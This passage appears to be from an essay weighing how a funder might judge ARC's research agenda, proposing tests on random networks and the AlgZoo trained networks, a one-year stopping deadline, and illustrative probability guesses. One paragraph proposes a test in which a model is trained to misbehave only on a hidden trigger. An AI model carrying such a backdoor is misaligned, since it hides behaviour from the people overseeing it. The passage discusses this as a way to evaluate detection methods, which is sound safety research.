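Failure on random networks would be more informative. ARC argues that a trained network still contains all the mess of a random one, with learned structure on top. If its methods can't handle the mess, they are unlikely to handle both. Suppose a funder starts with Christiano's 10 per cent and makes these guesses about two tests:

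| Test | Chance of passing if the agenda will work | Chance of passing if it won't | Chance it will work after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep random networks | 90% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| Small trained networks | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4% |

The guesses are invented, but any reasonable ones should show a similar pattern. Random networks are mainly useful for deciding when to stop, and trained networks for deciding when to expand.

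ARC already has a suitable set of trained networks in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny ones that do simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. AIcrowd's *Problem setup* describes them as uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. Christiano says explaining them would be a huge milestone. Matolcsi wrote that he would be extremely impressed and surprised if a single method explained several networks doing different tasks, and that this would give him hope for more realistic cases. A critic and the programme's director have therefore named nearly the same result in advance, which is rare in definitional research.

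A funder could reasonably multiply its support if ARC's program found explanations for several such networks without human help and then beat the best sampling methods on questions chosen by an outsider. The comparison should include importance sampling, because plain sampling is too easy to beat. A later test should involve a rare event. An outside team could train a model to misbehave only in response to a hidden trigger, and ARC would have to estimate how often the model misbehaves on inputs where sampling found no misbehaviour.

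A funder needs a deadline for stopping, because the matching sampling principle is only a claim that a good estimator exists, and ARC can always reply that nobody has found it yet. Christiano thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. A funder could therefore agree to stop if, after a year, no mechanistic method beats plain sampling on 32-layer random networks and ARC has explained none of the AlgZoo models. It should fix the size of the networks at the start, so that neither side can change it after seeing the results.

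Even success on trained networks would leave other parts of the plan unfinished. According to Winer, ARC still needs methods for handling real-world inputs, to which it has given little concrete thought, and a precise statement of what behaviour to reward, which he calls the most neglected part of the agenda. With a perfect estimator, developers could predict how often a detector will fire, but someone would still have to define a catastrophe well enough to build the detector.

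On present evidence, ARC deserves enough money to attempt the AlgZoo models, but a large expansion should wait until it succeeds with them. Its results on wide random networks are real, and it has opened its methods to outside competition for $150,000 in prizes, a small cost for a test that could have gone against it. But sampling has so far done better on deep networks, and ARC has not yet shown that an explanation of a trained network can do its intended job.
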